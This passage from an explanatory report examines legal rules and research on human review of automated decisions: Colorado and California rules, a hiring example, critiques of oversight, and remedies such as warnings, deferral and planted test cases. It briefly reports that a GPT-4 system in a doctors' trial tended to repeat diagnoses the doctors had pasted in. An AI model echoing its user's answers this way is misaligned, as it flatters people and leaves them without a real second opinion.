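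If the reviewer fails any part of the test, the business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. It must also tell them beforehand how it uses the system and what part a person plays. But employers do not have to offer the opt-out or appeal if they use a hiring tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception covers some of the tools that job applicants are most likely to encounter. The rules also exempt businesses that fall below all the privacy law's thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue.

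### Colorado's review after a refusal

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It applies when an AI output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person made that decision with care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an organisation must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person affected can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review.

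An output has material influence if it affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a minor factor. The first covered only trivial influences. The second would also let an organisation call an output minor if independent information played a significantly larger role. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose the second definition in a revised draft of 6 October.

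Under either definition, the department would presume material influence if the decision-maker saw an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* points out that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger this presumption. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the right knowledge and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information.

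The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. This could be a large gap. If a language model summarises 2,000 CVs and leaves out one applicant's reason for a year away from work, the recruiter may reject that applicant because of the omission, even though the model gave no score or recommendation.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) sets unusually detailed requirements for the review itself. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers may not influence her decision, AI may not assist her, and the organisation must protect her from retaliation. She has 45 days to respond with reasons specific to the evidence. The organisation must record when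 she did the review, what evidence she had and why she reached her conclusion. Where possible, it must suspend the refusal until she has finished.

The right to review exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which depends on factors such as the harm, the cost and the organisation's size. The organisation has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the department would presume that a review is reasonable.

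Two examples in the draft show how much the reviewer's task can vary. In one, a landlord's system counts rule violations against a tenant, including some that an investigation had cleared her of. The system lacks that fact, so running it again would not help, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's own evidence. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, then confirms the refusal without looking at anything else, so nobody considers whether the cut-off was sensible for this customer.

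The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. A reversal is a poor guide to the quality of a review, because most of the bail judges in Angelova's study made decisions worse when they overrode the algorithm.

These details may change again. The department held a hearing on 26 October, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting final rules. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the duty to comply, and objected that the draft requires more of reviewers than the statute does. Consumer groups, including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. The department has said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this promise would not bind it.

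On 27 April 2026, a federal court suspended enforcement of the 2024 law that SB 26-189 later replaced. The AI company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, then joined the state's attorney general in asking for the suspension. SB 26-189 drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the case, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review.

### One quick sign-off under five sets of rules

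Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 job applications. Its software scores them and recommends rejecting 1,800. A recruiter confirms each rejection in ten seconds without opening the application. She has the authority to change any result but never does.

| Rules | Does her sign-off take the decision outside them? | What can a rejected applicant ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because a token gesture does not count | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if an exception allows the automation at all |
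| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, because the oversight duties apply either way | An explanation of the system's role, but no new decision |
| UK rules | Probably not, because her involvement is not meaningful | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California | No, because she analyses no other information | An appeal or an opt-out, unless the hiring exception applies |
| Colorado | No, because her agreement triggers the presumption | Correction of wrong data, and human review if commercially reasonable |

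The sign-off falls short of the legal standard in all three jurisdictions, but the consequences differ. In the EU, the retailer might be acting unlawfully unless it can show that automation was necessary. European guidance accepts that automation can be necessary when tens of thousands of people apply, but the retailer's argument is much weaker with 2,000 applicants. In the UK, the retailer can continue if it provides the safeguards. In California, it may not have to offer applicants an appeal if the tool measures only their ability to do the job.

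In Colorado, the retailer's workload would depend on how many rejected applicants ask for a review. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, the retailer would get 90 requests, and the other 1,710 rejections would stand without anyone having read the applications.

Now suppose the recruiter gets five minutes for each rejection, or 150 hours in all. She reads the CV, understands the score and sometimes changes the result. Her review would probably satisfy California's test and take the decision outside the UK's rules on automated decisions. The decision might also fall outside Article 22, provided she does not draw too strongly on the score. In Colorado, the retailer would have some evidence to rebut the presumption.

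Applicants would have a person read their CVs before the decision, but could lose the right to a human review afterwards. Whether they are better off depends on how many of the software's mistakes the recruiter catches, and none of these oversight rules requires the retailer to measure that. Participants in Wilson's hiring experiment also read the CVs, but still reproduced nearly all of the system's bias.

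### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

The first of Green's two criticisms of human oversight policies is that they have little basis in evidence, because most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. In London, for example, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

The second is that the policies legitimise systems that governments should not be using. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing offenders, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing, and so is useless. He argues that if the court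 doubted the score's accuracy, it should have examined the score instead of relying on judges to correct any errors.

A judge can give some weight to a piece of evidence without letting it settle the matter, so the contradiction is less complete than Green suggests. But his practical point is good, because the court required a written warning about the score's weaknesses, and a judge cannot tell from such a warning which scores are wrong.

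Oversight can also shift blame onto the person using the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to use it. The detective was in the position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

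Some oversight rules may encourage worse decisions. Green notes that European and British guidance warned organisations that regulators may treat decisions as solely automated if a reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. If software is wrong 2% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time. Crenshaw, who wants lighter regulation, makes a similar complaint about Colorado's presumption, which applies even when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the machine. Constant agreement is a good reason to examine how a reviewer works, but it does not show that the reviewer is failing.

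### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify an algorithm in a written report on whether it is appropriate before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion almost alone, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people should decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research shows that it helps them.

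If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also have to show that people can do this. Green suggests testing the arrangement first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after adoption. None of the 41 policies required such tests before adoption.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. Green's proposal would place responsibility on the leaders who choose a system and let people object before it has harmed anyone.

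In the Robodebt case, a published explanation of income averaging might have exposed the method's legal and arithmetical faults before the first debt notice went out. But officials who misled other parts of the government about the scheme might have misled the public too. Approval can also legitimise a bad system, much as Green says a reviewer does. A council could vote for a tool that harms a minority, and the agency could then defend the tool by citing the vote.

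The evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Dane County's judges did better than the risk tool they were given, and Jobindex's recruiters made a skewed list more balanced. Green accepts that better design may improve oversight but says that how much is an open question. His main demand, that an agency should test its reviewers before relying on them, still holds despite these counterexamples, because nobody could have known in advance which courts or companies would get good results.

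While an agency gathers the required proof, people go on making the decisions alone, and they sometimes decide badly, as the car lender's underwriters did with difficult applications. A fair test would hold the existing human process to the same standard as the proposed system.

The proposal fits private companies less well, because a city council cannot hold a public meeting about every bank's scoring model, though Green thinks much of his criticism applies to them too. A regulator could ask for the evidence instead, as the FDA did before it authorised the eye-screening software IDx-DR.

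Laws on human review also serve purposes other than reducing errors. A rental applicant who can present new evidence and get specific reasons benefits even if the refusal stands, and some people would add that she is owed a human decision. But a recruiter who confirms a rejection in ten seconds does not provide these benefits, because they come from being heard.

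## How can human review be made to work?

Few laws on human review specify how to make reviewers good at their job. Researchers have tried changing what reviewers see on the screen and in what order, mostly in laboratory or online experiments with invented cases. Only two of these changes have evidence from real decisions: showing loan evaluators an algorithm's reasons, and having breast-screening software show its assessment only when its confidence is high. Workload and protection for reviewers who disagree with the AI may matter just as much, but hardly anyone has tested changes to them.

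### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation cannot use it as her starting point. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two others meant to make people think before accepting advice: a 30-second wait for the AI's answer, and a button people had to press to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons.

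When the AI was wrong, participants using these designs chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and reasons immediately and 49% for those without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than the other two. Over all the questions, accuracy was about the same with these designs (57%) as when participants saw the suggestion and reasons immediately (56%). This implies that participants using the designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from the designs. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

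Later laboratory results are no better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs of this kind did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Accuracy did not improve overall when people saw the AI's advice only on request, or only after they had disagreed with it. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's still abandoned correct answers.

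*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors. The doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that gave its own analysis and could then list where it and the doctor disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and doctors who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The trial shows that doctors can use good advice in either order, but it does not show whether they can catch bad advice, because the researchers did not plant errors.

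The trial also revealed a problem with consulting the AI after the doctor has made a diagnosis. Doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor's answers were included, but only 3% when they were not. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, so the software should finish its analysis before it receives the reviewer's.

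Having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's advice therefore seems more useful for detecting disagreement than for protecting them from bad advice. If an organisation stores a reviewer's first answer and sends large disagreements to another person, as Virginia Tech does with essay scores, the reviewer cannot quietly abandon a correct answer. Patients may also prefer this order. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI in imagined consultations disappeared when the doctor made an independent assessment first.

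### Warnings

A warning that an AI makes mistakes is easy to give and may help people catch them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a picture contained more dark or light cells. The AI was always wrong about one type of picture, which made up 10 of the 60 cases. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made mistakes on 13% of those pictures, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 29% for students who had read neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the task. The warning did not make students reject correct advice.

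Students who got no figure followed the AI's wrong advice most often, even though they afterwards estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. In a later experiment, people who used the AI after a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without it. The task was easy, so the AI could give them little help, but the result suggests that a warning reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. An organisation should still tell its reviewers that a system gets 4 cases in 100 wrong, instead of advertising 96% accuracy as the heart-sound trial did.

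People may welcome warnings without acting on them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested messages that appeared while people were using AI. When people rated warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters, they called them helpful 80% of the time. They also said they checked important claims more often. But in most interactions, people continued without explicitly responding to the warning, and direct scrutiny of the AI did not increase significantly.

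Giving reviewers experience with a system may work better than giving them a message about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An employer could therefore begin a reviewer's training with cases the system gets wrong, although seeing an algorithm fail can also make people reject its good advice.

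### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation should let a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but only if she reads it closely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Two common types of explanation show similar examples or highlight the facts that counted most. In a table of remedies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists both as having had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately.

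Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) accounts for such results by assuming people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A loan officer can verify "the March payslip shows £1,900" in seconds, but "the applicant's overall profile suggests elevated risk" gives her nothing to check.

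The field evidence from lending fits this account. Explanations helped the evaluators in Wang and colleagues' study, who could check the algorithm's reasons against its recommendation. Explanations also helped the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's study, who could presumably check those reasons against a long file.

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence has a weaker record. In the meal experiment, adding the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not improve on the explanation alone, and the table of remedies again lists no effect. Confidence scores are also misleading unless they are calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a system as calibrated if the predictions it makes with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

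### Teaching a system which cases to hand over

The software's confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases a person sees. In the simplest form of selective review, the software handles any case in which its confidence is above a threshold, such as 95%, and passes the rest to a person. This method doesn't account for whether the person would do any better on those cases.

A method called learning to defer takes the person's ability into account. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Developers train the system on past cases for which they know both the right answer and what a human expert decided. The system learns to predict the answer and, at the same time, to choose between its prediction and the expert's judgment. Suppose a bank's software gets 15% of applicants with irregular incomes wrong,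 while its loan officers, working alone, get 8% wrong. The software should hand those applicants to the officers. If it gets 20% of applicants with little credit history wrong but the officers get 25% wrong, it should decide those cases itself, even though it is less confident about them.

The method needs data that many organisations lack. A bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, and it can measure its officers' judgement only on the kinds of case they receive. The officers' abilities may also change after the training data ends.

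Neither a threshold nor learning to defer reliably catches confident errors. Even a perfectly calibrated system will be wrong in about 180 of 9,000 cases in which it is 98% confident, and its confidence score doesn't distinguish those cases from the other 8,820. A system may also be badly calibrated for a kind of case that was rare in its training data. If it has merged two people's credit records, for example, the result may look like an ordinary applicant with heavy debts. To find such errors, a person has to check a random sample of the confident cases.

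Handing over a case can also create new mistakes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians treating simulated patients whose acute respiratory failure could have any combination of three causes. The researchers withheld the AI's potentially harmful predictions and told the clinicians that it had abstained. This reduced the overall damage from bad advice, but clinicians more often failed to give a treatment the patient needed. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), clinicians told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. The experiment also assumed that the software could identify its own harmful predictions, which real systems do imperfectly.

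The field evidence comes from PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme. The software gave a prediction only when its confidence was high, labelling some mammograms as normal and warning radiologists about some suspicious ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than screening without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The study did not assign women to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. PRAIM supports withholding the software's uncertain predictions from radiologists, but it does not support letting the software close the confident cases alone, because radiologists still read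 the mammograms.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting invented files with wrong recommendations in their ordinary work. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If a bank plants 200 such files and its officers correct 80, their catch rate is 40%, give or take about 7 percentage points. With only 50 files, the margin would be about 14 points. Each officer sees only some of the files, so the bank can assess its officers as a group much sooner than individually.

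The bank also has to count how often officers overturn recommendations it knows to be right, which takes more files. If officers overturn 2% of correct recommendations, a test with 200 such files will produce about four false overrides, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. When the software is accurate, that difference can determine whether human review reduces errors at all.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. But the more errors the bank plants, the less the test resembles ordinary work, so the measured catch rate may be too high. The case for planting errors in AI review rests more on this kind of reasoning than on trials.

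Planted cases only work when people agree on what an error is. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant and found that they contradicted one another about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed he had seen a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. The paper concludes that nobody can measure how well reviewers detect errors until someone chooses a standard. A bank can plant a misread payslip, but a housing office cannot plant a wrong answer about which of two families in urgent need should get a flat until its managers decide what should count.

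### Time and the freedom to disagree

To protect review, managers would have to limit how many files a reviewer handles each day. They usually set a minimum instead. The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent 10 to 12 minutes on each written case. At 11 minutes a file, a reviewer can finish about 33 in six hours. A manager who expects 300 a day has decided that the reviewer will not read most of them. A limit removes one reason for not reading a file, but it does not guarantee careful work, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

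Reviewers also need to know that they will not be punished for a reasonable override. An employer that judged each override by its outcome would penalize bad luck and teach reviewers that agreeing with the AI is safer. It could instead ask whether the reviewer had evidence when she made the decision, and count both the AI's mistakes that she missed and her own over many cases. Tian Lu, who ran the loan experiments, advises in ASU News that banks set rules for when staff may override a recommendation and regularly review the effect on wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The rules could require a reason, such as a missing fact or a contradictory explanation, without limiting how many overrides an officer makes.

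Some field evidence suggests that incentives matter, but it is mixed. When the lender in Zhejiang began holding its officers accountable for defaults, some kinds of override improved and others got worse. Colorado's draft rules require protection from retaliation, but hardly anyone seems to have tested the effect of that protection alone.

### Keeping people for refusals, and hearing appeals

An organisation with few reviewers can let software approve applications but require a person to decide whether to refuse one. Reviewers can then focus on the decisions where a mistake hurts the applicant most. The ICO found the opposite pattern in recruitment, where low scorers got the least attention.

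Having people review only the refusals suits decisions without a fixed number of places. A bank that refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants could check every refusal in 500 hours, at 15 minutes each. An employer with 100 jobs and 10,000 applicants has to refuse 9,900 people, so it would have to review nearly every application. Even at the bank, nobody would check the approvals, and people who learn what the software accepts could exploit it. The bank's officers would also see the same recommendation, "refuse", on every real file, which might make them more likely to accept it. Utah's prescription pilot is moving towards automatic approval, but no trial has compared reviewing only refusals with reviewing everything.

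Appeals catch some of the mistakes that remain. The ICO expects employers that use automated recruitment tools to let candidates contest decisions and ask for human intervention, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The appeal should go to someone who had no part in the refusal. If she sees the applicant's evidence before the system's recommendation and her colleague's decision, she is less likely to anchor on them.

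Successful appeals alone do not show how many refusals were wrong, because some people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 30 win. If an independent reviewer then examines a random sample of 100 of the other 950 and finds 8 wrong refusals, about 76 of those 950 people were probably refused by mistake. The organisation would need to reopen more of their files, even if its appeals process works well.

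### The people around the reviewer

Reviewing can be dull, and boredom reduces vigilance. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they read students' conversations with the learning assistant and commented on its behaviour. The tutors called the work "tiring" and "like a chore". They disliked the repetition and, above all, not knowing whether their comments changed anything.

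After two months, the researchers let the tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with colleagues and receive feedback on their work. They also used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's instructions. The tutors valued the choice and the contact with one another, but they remained unsure whether their work had any effect. This suggests that developers should tell reviewers what happened to each problem they reported. The study took place in a real job, but it involved only eight people and the stakes were low. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught.

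Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people as well as between a reviewer and her software. Professionals develop their expertise by working with others, and an AI system whose output seems certain may discourage them from asking a colleague. Banks also wants reviewers to work with developers and stay in contact with the people their decisions affect. Nobody has tested this theory as a whole, but it fits the evidence that child-welfare workers resolve unclear cases by discussing them, and that the most useful facts in lending often came from talking to borrowers. A weekly meeting about disputed cases would be a simple way to start.

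### Figures worth recording

An organisation can use the following figures to show whether its review works. Collecting them in a trial before adopting the system would also meet much of Green's demand for evidence.

- The catch rate and false override rate, with the number of test cases behind each.
- The number of errors before and after review, in a random sample that independent experts have checked.
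- The error rate among confident cases that no reviewer saw.
- The time reviewers spend on each case, and how often they open the full file.
- How often reviewers change their first answer to match the AI's, and how often the change is right.
- The share of refusals that people appeal, the share of appeals that succeed, and the error rate among refusals that nobody appealed.
- Approval and refusal rates for different groups, before and after review.
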